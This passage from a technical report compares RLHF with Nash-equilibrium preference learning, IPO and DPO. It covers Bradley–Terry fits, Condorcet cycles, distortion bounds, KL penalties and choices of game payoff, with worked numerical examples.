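The RLHF policy gives the excellent response, H, more often than the Nash policy does, but it also gives the worst response, L, almost twice as often. H's lead over L in reward is five times M's, so RLHF gains most by moving probability to H. In win rate against the equilibrium policy, H's lead over L is only about 2.4 times M's. The Nash policy therefore does more to replace L with M, and it beats the RLHF policy 51.6 percent of the time.

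A theorem by Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, limits how much reward the Nash policy can give up in this way. They bound the logistic curve between straight lines, the steeper of which has the slope of 1/4 that gave us β ≈ 4τ. They prove the result for raters who may each have their own reward function, and a single shared reward is a special case. In that case, set the lowest reward to 0 and let Δ be the highest. The regularized Nash policy then earns at least a fraction

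4·(σ(Δ) − 1/2)/Δ

of the most that any policy could earn without moving farther from μ. This is 4 divided by the two-response value of β/τ for the same gap. The guarantee is 73 percent for the rewards 0, ln 2 and ln 9, and 20 percent for 0, 2 and 10. The actual figures in the two examples are above 99.9 percent and about 93 percent. The guarantee has to cover populations that disagree, which may explain why it is so far below them.

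### Exactly when a fixed reward is enough

For any one reference policy μ, we can replace the Bradley–Terry reward with one that reproduces the Nash policy π*, namely log(π*(y)/μ(y)). This reward may change with μ. A single reward works for every reference policy exactly when the preferences satisfy a certain condition.

*Claim.* Fix τ > 0. There is a function s with π*(y) ∝ μ(y)·exp(s(y)) for every reference policy μ if and only if there is a function u with

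P(y ≻ y') = 1/2 + u(y) − u(y') for all y and y'.

One direction follows from the calculation behind the 4τ rule, which is exact here. If the preferences have this form, then P(y ≻ π*) = 1/2 + u(y) − E_π*[u]. The last term is the same for every y, so π*(y) ∝ μ(y)·exp(u(y)/τ), and we can take s = u/τ.

For the other direction, suppose that such an s exists.

1. Comparing π*(y) ∝ μ(y)·exp(s(y)) with the equilibrium condition gives P(y ≻ π*) − P(y' ≻ π*) = τ·(s(y) − s(y')) for every pair. The right-hand side does not depend on μ.
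2. Every policy π that gives all responses positive probability is the equilibrium for some μ, namely the one proportional to π(y)·exp(−s(y)). So the equation in step 1 holds with any such π in place of π*.
3. Let π put nearly all its probability on y'. In the limit P(y ≻ π) becomes P(y ≻ y') and P(y' ≻ π) becomes 1/2. The equation then reads P(y ≻ y') − 1/2 = τ·(s(y) − s(y')), which is the required form with u = τ·s.

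When do Bradley–Terry preferences satisfy this condition? Since σ(t) = 1/2 + tanh(t/2)/2, they would need

u(y) − u(y') = tanh((r(y) − r(y'))/2)/2.

Take any three responses and write a for half the reward gap between the first and second, and b for half the gap between the second and third. The differences in u must add up, so tanh(a + b) must equal tanh a + tanh b. But the addition formula is

tanh(a + b) = (tanh a + tanh b) / (1 + tanh a · tanh b).

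The two can be equal only if the numerator is zero or the denominator is 1. The numerator is zero when b = −a, which means the first and third responses have equal rewards. The denominator is 1 when a or b is zero, which means two neighboring responses have equal rewards. So at least two of any three responses must have the same reward, and rewards can take at most two distinct values over the whole set.

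If responses have only two distinct reward values, the RLHF and Nash policies can agree, however many responses share each value. For example, suppose raters only distinguish acceptable replies from unacceptable ones, and prefer the acceptable ones with probability p. The two policies are then equal at the value of β/τ given in the two-response table. With a third level of quality, they no longer agree for at least some reference policies.

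It need not do so for all of them. Suppose the rewards are 0, ln 2 and ln 9, τ = 0.2, and the reference policy gives L, M and H probabilities of about 0.71, 0.19 and 0.10. The equilibrium probabilities are then about 0.39, 0.20 and 0.41, and against this mixture the leads happen to have the ratio 3.17. RLHF with β = 1.054 gives the same policy. With a uniform reference policy, however, the match disappears. A developer could not rely on such a coincidence, because the reference policy differs from prompt to prompt.

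The condition also shows how much the penalty matters. Without a penalty, the two methods coincide for every strictly increasing link function from reward gaps to probabilities. Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, show a similar result for policies that maximize the average of h(P(y ≻ y')) against a fixed opponent, where h is any increasing function. Under Bradley–Terry and without a KL penalty, every h gives the same optimal policy. RLHF corresponds to taking log-odds as h, and NLHF is a game in which h leaves the probability unchanged. They also point out that different functions h stretch some differences in probability and compress others. Under a penalty, these distortions affect how far the policy moves toward each response. The game's payoff can also be chosen differently. Ye, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from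 Human Feedback with General Preference Model*, say they used raw probabilities "mostly for historical reasons" and mention log-odds as an alternative.

### Limits on the policy act like a penalty

Even without a penalty, the two methods can also differ if the model cannot reach every policy. Munos and colleagues show this with an example in which L, M and H have rewards 0, ln 2 and ln 9, and the model can choose only policies that give L exactly twice as often as H.

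Suppose M is a short, cautious answer, H is a detailed answer that is right, and L is a detailed answer that is wrong. Two thirds of the model's detailed answers are wrong, and training can change only how often it gives detailed answers. Every available policy is then a mixture of always giving M and a gamble that produces L with probability 2/3 and H with probability 1/3.

The gamble has an expected reward of ln(9)/3, or about 0.732, while M has a reward of ln 2, or about 0.693. The reward maximizer therefore always takes the gamble. But M beats the gamble with probability

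2/3 × 2/3 + 1/3 × 2/11 = 50/99.

A reward maximizer thus loses to another available policy at odds of 50 to 49. Always giving M is the Nash policy within this class, because every other available policy sometimes takes the gamble, which is more likely to lose to M than to beat it, and has only an even chance against M the rest of the time.

The margin is small here because the example has small reward gaps. If the rewards of L, M and H are instead 0, 5 and 16, the gamble still has the higher expected reward, 5.33 against 5, but M now beats it 66 percent of the time. M almost always beats L and almost always loses to H, so its win rate is close to the probability that the gamble produces L. H's large reward gives the gamble the higher average, but it can't raise H's probability of beating M above 1.

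This example and the KL penalty have the same effect: the model can no longer simply choose the best response, so it must choose among mixtures. For the KL penalty we can make the connection exact. Suppose π* is the regularized Nash policy and π' is any other policy. Player two cannot gain by switching from π* to π', so

P(π' ≻ π*) − τ·KL(π', μ) ≤ 1/2 − τ·KL(π*, μ).

If π' is no farther from μ than π* is, this implies that P(π' ≻ π*) is at most 1/2. So π* is an ordinary Nash policy, with no penalty in the payoff, among policies whose KL divergence from μ is at most KL(π*, μ). Gölz and colleagues prove this and its converse, that a Nash policy within such a limit is also a regularized Nash policy for some penalty strength. They state the corresponding result for RLHF. So whenever the two regularized policies have the same KL divergence from μ, they solve two different problems over the same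 set of policies.

Munos and colleagues also describe the connection in the other direction, using a penalty to imitate their fixed ratio. The model first chooses how often to give M, then divides the remaining probability between L and H, with a strong KL penalty for departing from a 2-to-1 ratio. As the penalty grows, the available policies approach the restricted class. The optimal RLHF policy then approaches the gamble, while the optimal policy for the game approaches M.

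A language model is subject to both kinds of limit during training. The developer can weaken the KL penalty, but the limits from shared parameters remain at any β or τ. Even with no penalty, a model that cannot tell in advance which of its detailed answers are right still has to choose between M and the gamble.

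## The case for the Nash policy when no single reward fits

In the last section, a single reward explained every comparison, even where the RLHF and Nash policies differed. When no single reward can do this, RLHF still fits one, and its target then depends on how the fit resolves disagreements among raters. The Nash policy doesn't require fitting a reward.

### Averaging raters breaks Bradley–Terry

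A population can violate the Bradley–Terry model even if every rater in it follows the model. Suppose half the raters give three responses the rewards 0, 2 and 4, and the other half are indifferent and choose at random. The first half prefer the better of two neighboring responses with probability σ(2) = 0.881, and the best to the worst with probability σ(4) = 0.982. Averaging these with the other half's probability of 1/2 gives population preferences of 0.690 for each neighboring pair and 0.741 for the extreme pair.

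Under Bradley–Terry, the odds on the extreme pair should be the product of the odds on the two neighboring pairs, so odds of 2.23 on each would give 4.97, a probability of 0.833. The actual probability is lower because the indifferent raters keep every probability below 0.75, however strongly the others feel. If the three responses appear equally often in the data, the best-fitting rewards for neighboring responses are 0.63 apart, while the averages of the raters' own rewards are 1 apart.

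The two methods still agree here without a KL penalty, since the same response wins every comparison. But stronger disagreements can produce any of the majority patterns in this section. A rater whose rewards for two responses differ by 10 picks the higher-reward one more than 99.99 percent of the time. A population of such raters therefore behaves almost exactly like voters with fixed rankings, whose majorities can form a Condorcet cycle.

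### What the fitted reward measures

To see what RLHF maximizes in such cases, let both responses in each comparison come from the same policy π, and let each response have its own reward. With unlimited data, fitting the reward means maximizing

the sum over y and y' of π(y)·π(y')·P(y ≻ y')·log σ(r(y) − r(y')).

The derivative of log σ(t) is 1 − σ(t). Collecting the terms that contain one response z, we find that the derivative with respect to r(z) is

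π(z) times the sum over y of π(y)·[P(z ≻ y) − σ(r(z) − r(y))].

At the best fit this is zero for every z, so

P(z ≻ π) = the sum over y of π(y)·σ(r(z) − r(y)).

The left side is z's actual win rate against π, and the right side is its win rate under the fitted model. This is the result of Munos and colleagues used earlier. The fitted reward ranks responses by win rate because the right side increases with r(z). Halpern and colleagues trace the equation to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 work on tournament results. Voting theorists call the ranking by average win rate the Borda rule.

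In Liu and colleagues' example, two raters have the ranking X, Y, Z and three have Z, X, Y. The example shows that a fit can match the averages but still be wrong about individual pairs. With equal sampling, the actual and fitted probabilities are as follows.

| Comparison | Share of raters | Fitted model |
|---|---|---|
| X over Z | 0.40 | 0.58 |
| X over Y | 1.00 | 0.82 |
| Z over Y | 0.60 | 0.78 |

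Each response's average is the same in both columns, but the fitted model ranks X above Z, even though a majority prefers Z, the Condorcet winner. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives the same example with colors and counts each option's wins across all raters and opponents: 7 for X, 6 for Z and 2 for Y. It calls RLHF's choice of X counterintuitive.

The fitted reward also depends on which responses the developer sampled. Munos and colleagues prove that this happens whenever Bradley–Terry fails. Suppose the fitted model is wrong about y against y', but y's overall fitted win rate equals its actual win rate. Sampling y' more often and everything else less often changes these two rates by different amounts, so they no longer match and the old reward is no longer the best fit. A model of the preference probabilities takes both responses as input and avoids this problem in principle,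 because each pair has its own correct probability however often it appears.

This matters in practice because language models produce many versions of the same answer. In the five-rater example, RLHF switches to Z when Y makes up less than one-fifth of the responses. Adding three paraphrases of Z causes this switch, because Y is then one response in six. Halpern and colleagues report that exact copies do not change the unregularized Nash policy, except in how the copies split their probability. Near-copies can change it, however similar they are.

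In the derivation, every response had its own reward, but real reward models share parameters across responses, which can cause worse errors. Halpern and colleagues describe a theorem by Luise Ge and colleagues that when rewards are linear in a fixed set of features, the best fit can rank one response below another even when every rater prefers the first.

### When the Nash policy is a single response

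Liu and colleagues prove that, without ties or a KL penalty, the Nash policy always gives the same response if and only if there is a Condorcet winner. The proof that a Condorcet winner is enough is in the first section. Conversely, if always giving y is a Nash policy, then no response beats y. Since there are no ties, y beats every other response and is therefore the Condorcet winner.

If there is no Condorcet winner, the Nash policy must mix at least three responses. If it mixed only A and B, and a majority preferred A to B, then always giving A would tie when the mixture gave A and win when it gave B, so the mixture would not be a Nash policy. The Nash policy need not include every response in a cycle. Liu and colleagues give a cycle of four responses in which the only Nash policy gives three of them with probability 1/3 each and never gives the fourth, although the fourth beats one of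 the others two times in three.

They use the theorem to sort preferences into four scenarios, again with no ties and a vanishing penalty.

| Preferences | Nash policy | RLHF policy |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry holds | Condorcet winner | Condorcet winner |
| No cycle, but Bradley–Terry fails | Condorcet winner | Response with the highest average win rate, which may not be the Condorcet winner |
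| A cycle, but also a Condorcet winner | Condorcet winner | As in the row above |
| No Condorcet winner | Mixture of three or more responses | One response |

In the second and third scenarios, a developer can correct RLHF's choice without solving a game. Halpern and colleagues note that many developers collect several votes on each pair and keep only the majority's choice before fitting the reward. The fit then ranks responses by how many majority contests they win, which voting theorists call the Copeland rule. A Condorcet winner therefore comes first, as it does with one label per pair. With the five raters, Z wins two contests, X one and Y none. This method needs enough votes per pair to identify the majority, and it discards the size of each majority.

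Only the fourth scenario calls for something that a single reward can't supply, because maximizing a reward never requires mixing.

### How often there is no majority winner

Liu and colleagues estimate how often this scenario occurs, assuming that every rater has a strict ranking. For three responses, they find that about 6 percent of the possible ways to divide a population among the six rankings produce a cycle. For larger numbers they consider a panel of m raters, at least three, who independently draw rankings of n responses from one of two distributions:

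- Under *impartial culture*, all rankings are equally likely.
- Under the *Luce model*, each response y has a weight λ(y) between two fixed positive bounds. A rater fills in the ranking from the top, choosing each time among the remaining responses with probabilities proportional to their weights.

Under both, if m stays fixed while n grows, the probability of a cycle approaches 1 exponentially fast. The probability of a Condorcet winner approaches zero more slowly. Ignoring logarithmic factors, it falls like 1/√n for three raters, like 1/n for an even number of raters, and at a rate between the two for larger odd numbers. The probability of a Condorcet winner still approaches zero if a small enough minority of the raters have arbitrary rankings. Liu and colleagues conclude that reward models will usually fail to represent human preferences, and that Nash policies will usually mix.

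This conclusion depends heavily on the panel being small. Under the Luce model, a randomly drawn rater prefers y to y' with probability λ(y)/(λ(y) + λ(y')), which is the Bradley–Terry model with reward ln λ(y). The population therefore has no cycles if the weights λ differ, and the RLHF and Nash policies coincide when there is no penalty. Cycles appear because the majority in a small panel often differs by chance from the majority in the population. If one response has twice the weight of another, two thirds of the population prefer it, but a panel of three favors the other 26 percent of the time. With a panel of 101, this happens less than once in a thousand draws.

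In the theorem, cycles become certain as the number of responses grows. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* describes this as happening when the pool of annotators grows, but adding raters to a Luce panel makes cycles among a given set of responses rarer, as long as the weights differ.

So a defender of RLHF can accept the theorem and still expect cycles to be rare in a large population. Only measured preferences, covered in a later section, can show whether this is right. The theorem is a stronger argument against RLHF when the panel itself is the group to be satisfied, such as a committee of five experts choosing among hundreds of drafts.

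### Small shifts and mixed policies

If there is a cycle, it also matters how the two methods respond to small changes. Munos and colleagues describe a population of three types. Type 1 always prefers A to B, type 2 always prefers B to C, and type 3 always prefers C to A. Each type chooses at random between any other pair. With equal numbers of each type, every majority in the cycle is 2/3. Now suppose type 1's share of the population falls to 1/3 − ε and each of the other shares rises to 1/3 + ε/2.

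| ε | RLHF, no penalty | Nash: A | Nash: B | Nash: C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | always B | 0.338 | 0.338 | 0.323 |
| 0 | all tied | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| −0.01 | always A | 0.328 | 0.328 | 0.343 |

When the share of type 1 in the population rises from just below a threshold to just above it, the RLHF policy switches completely from B to A, while no Nash probability changes by more than 0.02. Munos and colleagues argue that the Nash policy is more stable and better aligned with the diversity of the population.

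The argument from stability is weaker than the table suggests. A KL penalty removes the jump in RLHF, as with the near-ties discussed earlier, because the fitted rewards of A and B differ by only about 0.02 when ε = 0.01. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) points out that without a penalty, the Nash policy also jumps when there are only two responses and they are nearly tied. The Nash policy changes smoothly in the three-type example because the cycle persists on both sides of the tie.

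A larger problem for the argument from diversity is that the mixture makes the Nash policy hard to beat but need not represent the types in proportion to their numbers. If we increase ε to 0.3, type 1 is 3.3 percent of the population, and types 2 and 3 are 48.3 percent each. Munos and colleagues' formula then gives a Nash policy that outputs A and B with probability 0.483 each and C with probability 0.033. Only 3.3 percent of raters actively prefer A to anything, yet the policy outputs A almost half the time. The policy almost never outputs C, which 48.3 percent actively prefer to A. A also has the lowest average win rate of the three.

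Kim and colleagues generalize this criticism. They require a response's probability to be at least some positive multiple of the share of raters who rank it first, and prove that neither method guarantees this. Picking a rater at random and returning that rater's favorite response is exactly proportional. However, no method can compute this rule from pairwise probabilities alone, because populations with different favorites can produce the same pairwise probabilities.

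They also list a property that RLHF without a penalty has and the Nash policy lacks: moving a response up in some raters' rankings should never make it less likely. Suppose 20 percent of raters rank the responses A, B, C; 20 percent A, C, B; 40 percent B, C, A; and 20 percent C, A, B. Each majority in the cycle is 60 percent, and the Nash policy gives each response with probability 1/3. Now suppose those who rank A, C, B change to A, B, C. The only comparison that changes is B against C, where B's majority rises to 80 percent. But the Nash probability of B falls to 0.2, and that of A rises to 0.6. Always giving B would now beat the old even mixture 57 percent of the time, so the Nash policy must give A more often, because A beats B. RLHF, by contrast, goes from a three-way tie to always giving B.

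Whether mixing is desirable depends on the prompt. If there are several good drafts of the student's email and raters' tastes form a cycle, giving different students different drafts does little harm. If a question has one correct answer, a cycle more likely means that raters are making mistakes, and a policy that mixes would leave correctness to chance.

### How much satisfaction each method can lose

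The comparisons so far have judged policies by which one wins. Gölz and colleagues instead judge them by raters' average satisfaction, which supports the Nash policy without assuming that majority rule is good in itself.

In their model, each rater values every response between 0 and 1 and prefers x to y with probability σ(η·(u(x) − u(y))), where u is that rater's utility. The parameter η measures how reliably raters choose what they value more. (Gölz and colleagues call it β, which in this report is the strength of the KL penalty.) Each rater's preferences follow a Bradley–Terry model, but the combined preferences of the population may not. A method's *distortion* is the highest average utility that any allowed policy achieves, divided by the average utility of the method's policy, in the population where this ratio is largest. A distortion of 2 means the method always achieves at least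 half the highest average utility possible.

The Nash policy's distortion without a penalty is exactly

D(η) = (η/2)·(1 + e^(−η))/(1 − e^(−η)).

The proof of the upper bound is short. For utilities between 0 and 1, the logistic curve lies between two straight lines, and averaging over raters gives

P(x ≻ y) − 1/2 ≤ η·(U(x)/4 − ℓ·U(y)),

where U is average utility and ℓ = (σ(η) − 1/2)/η. Because this bound is linear in U, it also holds for policies. Let y come from the policy with the highest average utility. The Nash policy wins at least half the time against it, so the left side is at least zero. The best policy's utility is therefore at most 1/(4ℓ) times the Nash policy's, and 1/(4ℓ) equals D(η).

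No method can guarantee more if each rater supplies only one comparison. Gölz and colleagues construct a population in which a small minority greatly values one response and everyone else slightly prefers every other response. They size the minority so that raters split exactly 50–50 on every pair. The data then don't show which response the minority values, although its average utility is D(η) times that of the rest. Even if raters supply more comparisons, the same limit applies to both RLHF and the Nash policy, but a method that uses the links between one rater's answers might do better.

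RLHF has weaker guarantees, and the gap widens once the policy has to stay near a reference.

| Setting | Nash policy | RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| No KL limit | D(η), about η/2 for large η | More than D(η) and at most D(η)²; at least about η for large η |
| KL limit | at most D(η) | Can grow exponentially with η |
| KL limit, and the two responses in a pair not drawn independently | at most D(η) | No limit for any given η |

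If raters choose their least valued response over their most valued one 1 percent of the time, η is about 4.6. The Nash policy then achieves at least 43 percent (1/2.34) of the best average utility. Without a KL limit, the upper bound of 5.5 for RLHF guarantees only 18 percent.

The guarantee also holds with a KL penalty, because the regularized Nash policy is also the Nash policy among all policies no farther from μ than it is. For any penalty strength and any reference policy, its average utility is at least 1/D(η) times that of the best policy within that distance. The previous section gave this bound for a single shared reward, but it holds however the raters disagree.

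A numerical version of Gölz and colleagues' construction shows how a KL limit hurts RLHF. It uses η = 4.6 and three responses, called popular, modest and niche. For 96 percent of raters, their utilities are 1, 0.22 and 0. The other 4 percent value the niche response at 1 and the others at 0. The modest response beats the niche one 70 percent of the time. But the niche response beats the popular one 4.9 percent of the time, compared with 4.6 percent for the modest one, because its few supporters almost always choose it.

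If 99 percent of the sampled responses are the popular one, that small difference determines the average win rates, and the fitted reward is higher for the niche response than for the modest one. Now suppose the reference policy almost never gives the popular response, and the KL limit lets the policy choose freely only between the other two. RLHF then picks the niche response, which has an average utility of 0.04, while the Nash policy picks the modest one, which has an average utility of 0.21.

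The example requires comparison data very unlike what the reference policy produces. Developers often sample the compared responses from the reference policy, and Gölz and colleagues leave open how large RLHF's distortion can be in that case, though the lower bound without a KL limit still holds. Their exponential result is therefore more relevant to reusing old comparison data for a different model than to ordinary RLHF.

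### Strength of preference

A distortion bound describes the worst population, and RLHF can do better than the Nash policy on a particular one. This happens with the five raters if they choose with η = 4.6 instead of following their rankings exactly. Two of them value X, Y and Z at 1, 0.5 and 0, and the other three value Z, X and Y at 1, 0.5 and 0. Z is still the Condorcet winner, beating X 55 percent of the time and Y 63 percent, so the Nash policy always gives Z. X beats Y 91 percent of the time and has the highest average win rate, so RLHF gives X. X has an average utility of 0.70, compared with 0.60 for Z.

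X does better because everyone finds it at least fairly good, while two of the five find Z worthless. The majority for Z over X doesn't show this, but X's large win over Y partly does. Now suppose the three supporters of Z value X at only 0.1. The average utility of X falls to 0.46, and RLHF switches to Z. The Nash policy gives Z in both cases because Z has a majority in both. In this example, RLHF's choice depends on how much raters care, while the Nash policy depends only on which option the majority prefers in each comparison.

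Halpern and colleagues describe this as a general tendency of the Borda rule to favor broadly acceptable responses over those preferred by a narrow majority. Critics reply that it rewards blandness, since a distinctive answer that some raters love and others dislike will often lose to one that nobody minds. The rule also measures strength of preference only indirectly, through comparisons with whatever other responses are in the data. In the first version of the example, RLHF chooses X only if Y makes up more than about 15 percent of the sample. With less of Y, it chooses Z and loses as much utility as the Nash policy does.

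## Probabilities or log-odds as the payoff

The preference game differs from RLHF in having an opponent and in averaging win probabilities instead of rewards. Under Bradley–Terry, differences in reward are log-odds of winning. If we keep the opponent but use log-odds as the payoff, the game has the same target policy as RLHF whenever Bradley–Terry holds, even with a KL penalty. The disagreement under Bradley–Terry therefore comes from using probabilities as the payoff, not from having an opponent.

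Let player one receive Ψ(P(y ≻ y')) when the two policies produce y and y', where Ψ is a function the developer chooses. NLHF uses the probability itself as the payoff, so Ψ(q) = q.

### Why the log-odds game is RLHF

Take Ψ(q) = ln(q/(1 − q)), the log-odds. Under Bradley–Terry, the payoff is then

Ψ(P(y ≻ y')) = r(y) − r(y').

Averaging over both policies and adding the usual penalties gives player one

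E_π[r] − E_π'[r] − τ·KL(π, μ) + τ·KL(π', μ).

Now collect the terms that belong to each player. With J(π) = E_π[r] − τ·KL(π, μ), the payoff is

J(π) − J(π').

J is the RLHF objective with β = τ. Player one controls only J(π) and maximizes it. Player two minimizes the whole expression, which means maximizing J(π'). The game therefore splits into two copies of the RLHF problem, each with the same unique solution, μ(y)·exp(r(y)/τ) after normalization. Ye and colleagues point out this split in a remark on their choice of payoff.

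The RLHF policy is the best reply to every opposing policy when the payoff is log-odds. With raw probabilities, the best reply depends on the opponent, as the example with L, M and H showed.

No other payoff does this for all Bradley–Terry preferences. Suppose Ψ is increasing, with Ψ(1/2) = 0 and Ψ(1 − q) = −Ψ(q). The earlier proof about fixed rewards still works if we replace P(y ≻ y') − 1/2 with Ψ(P(y ≻ y')). A single reward then reproduces the equilibrium for every reference policy only if Ψ(P(y ≻ y')) = u(y) − u(y') for some function u. Write g(t) = Ψ(σ(t)) for the payoff at a reward gap of t. For three responses separated by gaps a and b, the differences in u must add up, so

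g(a + b) = g(a) + g(b).

The only increasing functions that satisfy this for all a and b are g(t) = c·t with c > 0. Ψ is therefore a multiple of the log-odds, and the constant c only rescales τ.

### The same identity with a fixed opponent

A version of this result is older than NLHF. Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, considered a policy that competes against a fixed opponent ν, such as the model that produced the comparison data. Their objective, ΨPO, is to maximize

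E[Ψ(P(y ≻ y'))] − τ·KL(π, μ), with y drawn from π and y' from ν.

Since ν doesn't change, this is an RLHF problem whose reward for y is its average payoff against ν. The solution is therefore

π(y) ∝ μ(y)·exp(E_ν[Ψ(P(y ≻ y'))]/τ).

With log-odds and Bradley–Terry preferences, the average payoff is r(y) − E_ν[r]. The second term doesn't depend on y, so it cancels, leaving the RLHF policy for any ν. Azar and colleagues prefer to use the probability itself, Ψ(q) = q, and call the resulting method identity preference optimization (IPO).

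IPO and NLHF use the same payoff against different opponents. If we replace the fixed ν in the formula with π itself, we get the condition for the regularized Nash policy. *Provably Efficient Direct Primal-Dual Optimization for Constrained Preference Learning* (2025) cites a related 2024 result that minimizing the IPO loss on comparisons collected during training is equivalent to finding a Nash equilibrium by self-play.

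For L, M and H, with rewards 0, ln 2 and ln 9 and a uniform reference policy, the targets are as follows.

| Payoff | Opponent | τ | L | M | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | Uniform policy (IPO) | 0.2 | 0.087 | 0.174 | 0.740 |
| Probability | The policy itself (NLHF) | 0.2 | 0.095 | 0.158 | 0.747 |
| Log-odds | Any (RLHF) | 1 | 0.083 | 0.167 | 0.750 |

In this example, IPO gives M a probability closer to RLHF's than to the Nash policy's, because the weaker responses L and M have a better chance of winning against a uniform opponent than against one that usually answers with H.

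### When raters nearly all agree

Azar and colleagues prefer probabilities because log-odds grow without bound as a preference approaches certainty. Raising a preference from 0.99 to 0.999 changes the probability by less than one percentage point, but it raises the log-odds by 2.31, from 4.60 to 6.91. Raising a preference from 0.5 to 0.91 increases the log-odds by the same amount, so a log-odds payoff rewards both improvements equally.

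The penalty for leaving the reference policy is then weakest where raters agree most. Suppose A is the better of two responses, and the reference policy gives it only 1 percent of the time. The table shows how often the trained policy gives A.

| Raters who prefer A | Log-odds payoff, τ = 1 | Probability payoff, τ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 99 percent | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| 99.9 percent | 0.91 | 0.60 |
| All | 1.00 | 0.60 |

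If raters unanimously prefer A, the log-odds are infinite. The policy then always gives A, whether τ is 1 or 1,000, and the reference policy has no influence. With probabilities, A's lead over the other response can't exceed 1/2, so the difference in tilt can't exceed 1/(2τ). The IPO loss includes this limit explicitly. For each recorded comparison, training pushes the difference in tilt between the winner and the loser toward 1/(2τ), and the loss increases if the difference is above or below that value.

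A small sample of raters will often agree unanimously on a pair that divides raters as a whole, as most pairs do. If 80 percent of raters prefer A, a random sample of five will all choose A about one time in three. Preference datasets often contain only one label per pair, so every such pair looks unanimous. Azar and colleagues tested this case with three responses, comparing each pair once, and one response won both of its comparisons. DPO moved essentially all probability to that response at every τ they tried, while IPO stayed near the reference policy when τ was large.

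This objection is stronger against DPO than against RLHF with a separate reward model, as Azar and colleagues acknowledge. A reward model never outputs an infinite reward, and developers usually regularize it, so it underfits unanimous comparisons, which keeps the penalty effective. DPO lacks this protection because it has no separate reward model.

It can also make sense to count extreme preferences heavily. A model that goes from 99 to 99.9 percent correct on arithmetic problems makes nine tenths fewer errors. This raises the log-odds payoff substantially but the raw probability by only 0.9 percentage points. But a near-unanimous preference may be unimportant. Almost every rater will prefer a reply without a typo to the same reply with one, and log-odds treat this as a huge difference in quality even if each rater cares very little about it. Neither payoff distinguishes the two cases, because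 pairwise choices record which response raters prefer, not how much they care.

### Log-odds when Bradley–Terry fails

When preferences don't follow the Bradley–Terry model, log-odds are no longer additive, and methods that were identical under the model no longer coincide. Azar and colleagues give an example with four responses. The fourth beats each of the others 75 percent of the time, so it is the Condorcet winner. The other three form a cycle: the first beats the second 99 percent of the time, the second beats the third 75 percent of the time, and the third beats the first 75 percent of the time.

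Against an opponent that gives all four responses equally often, the fourth response has average log-odds of 0.82 and the first has 0.60. If we raise the 99 percent to 99.9, the first response's average rises to 1.18, and a policy that maximizes average log-odds switches to it. The Condorcet winner hasn't changed, but the first response's lopsided win over one weak response lifts its average above the fourth's despite its two losses.

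Azar and colleagues report that DPO picked the first response in their experiment even at 99 percent, which they attribute to that lopsided victory. But if all pairs are equally common in the data, a Bradley–Terry fit ranks responses by average win rate, which is 0.69 for the fourth response and 0.50 for the first. In that case DPO's target can't explain the result, which more likely comes from sampling or training.

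Averaging log-odds and fitting a Bradley–Terry reward by maximum likelihood are therefore different ways to get a reward from preferences that no Bradley–Terry reward fits exactly. Averaging each response's log-odds against a uniform opponent gives the rewards whose differences are closest to the actual log-odds in squared error. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (2026) uses a projection of this kind to score language models. The projection recovers the true rewards whenever Bradley–Terry holds.

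A developer can also keep the log-odds payoff and let the opponent adapt. The fourth response is then the solution at 99 percent, 99.9 percent and any other figure below 100, because a player who always gives it never gets a negative payoff. This follows from a general result about which payoffs respect majorities.

### Which payoffs respect majorities

In *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025) ask what conditions Ψ must satisfy for the game to have three properties. They assume no ties and no KL penalty, and they allow Ψ to be any finite-valued function, even one that decreases in places. The game may then treat the two players differently, so they study player one's equilibrium policy.

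**Condorcet consistency.** The game has this property exactly when

- Ψ(t) ≥ Ψ(1/2) for t above 1/2, and
- Ψ(t) < Ψ(1/2) for t below 1/2.

These conditions are enough for the same reason as with raw probabilities. A policy that always gives the Condorcet winner guarantees a payoff of at least Ψ(1/2), and every other policy gets less than Ψ(1/2) against it. This argument depends only on whether payoffs are above or below Ψ(1/2), not on how far.

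**Mixed solutions.** Suppose the game is Condorcet consistent and Ψ is continuous at 1/2. Then every solution mixes several responses when there is no Condorcet winner exactly when, in addition,

Ψ(t) + Ψ(1 − t) ≥ 2Ψ(1/2) for all t.

**Smith consistency.** The Smith set is the smallest nonempty set of responses whose members all beat every response outside it. If there is a Condorcet winner, the set contains only that response. If three responses form a cycle and each beats a fourth, the set contains the three. A method is Smith consistent if it never gives a response outside the Smith set. For Ψ continuous at 1/2, this holds exactly when Ψ(t) < Ψ(1/2) for t below 1/2 and

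Ψ(t) + Ψ(1 − t) = 2Ψ(1/2) for all t.

Under this equation, one player's gain from a win, relative to a tie, equals the other player's loss. This makes the game symmetric, and any payoff that satisfies the equation also satisfies the other two conditions.

Raw probabilities satisfy the theorem's conditions, since t + (1 − t) = 1. Log-odds do too, since they are negative below 1/2 and zero at 1/2, and ln(t/(1 − t)) + ln((1 − t)/t) = 0. The log-odds game therefore extends RLHF, coinciding with it under Bradley–Terry and staying within the Smith set when Bradley–Terry fails. However, the theorem requires Ψ to be finite, so it covers log-odds only if no pair is unanimous.

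A defender of RLHF may not want this extension, because it no longer ranks responses by average win rate. In the five-rater example with noisy choices, the log-odds game selects Z, the Condorcet winner, even though X, which standard RLHF selected, has higher average utility.

The symmetry condition matters in practice. Take Ψ(t) = ln t, so that player one receives the logarithm of the probability of winning. This payoff is Condorcet consistent, but ln t + ln(1 − t) is less than 2·ln(1/2) unless t = 1/2. Let A, B and C form a cycle with majorities of 90 percent, and let each beat D 60 percent of the time. A player who mixes A, B and C evenly receives, against A,

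(ln 0.5 + ln 0.1 + ln 0.9)/3 = −1.03.

A player who always gives D receives at least ln 0.4 = −0.92. Against an opponent who mixes A, B and C evenly, every other policy receives less than −0.92, so the only solution is "always D", even though D is the one response that loses to all the others. With this payoff, a likely loss lowers the score much more than a likely win raises it, and D's probability of winning is never below 0.4.

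An asymmetry in the other direction causes a different failure. With Ψ(t) = t², solutions mix, but they can include inferior responses. Suppose six responses form two cycles of three, and within each cycle every response beats the next 90 percent of the time. Every response in the upper cycle beats every response in the lower one 55 percent of the time. One solution puts 26 percent of its probability on the lower cycle.

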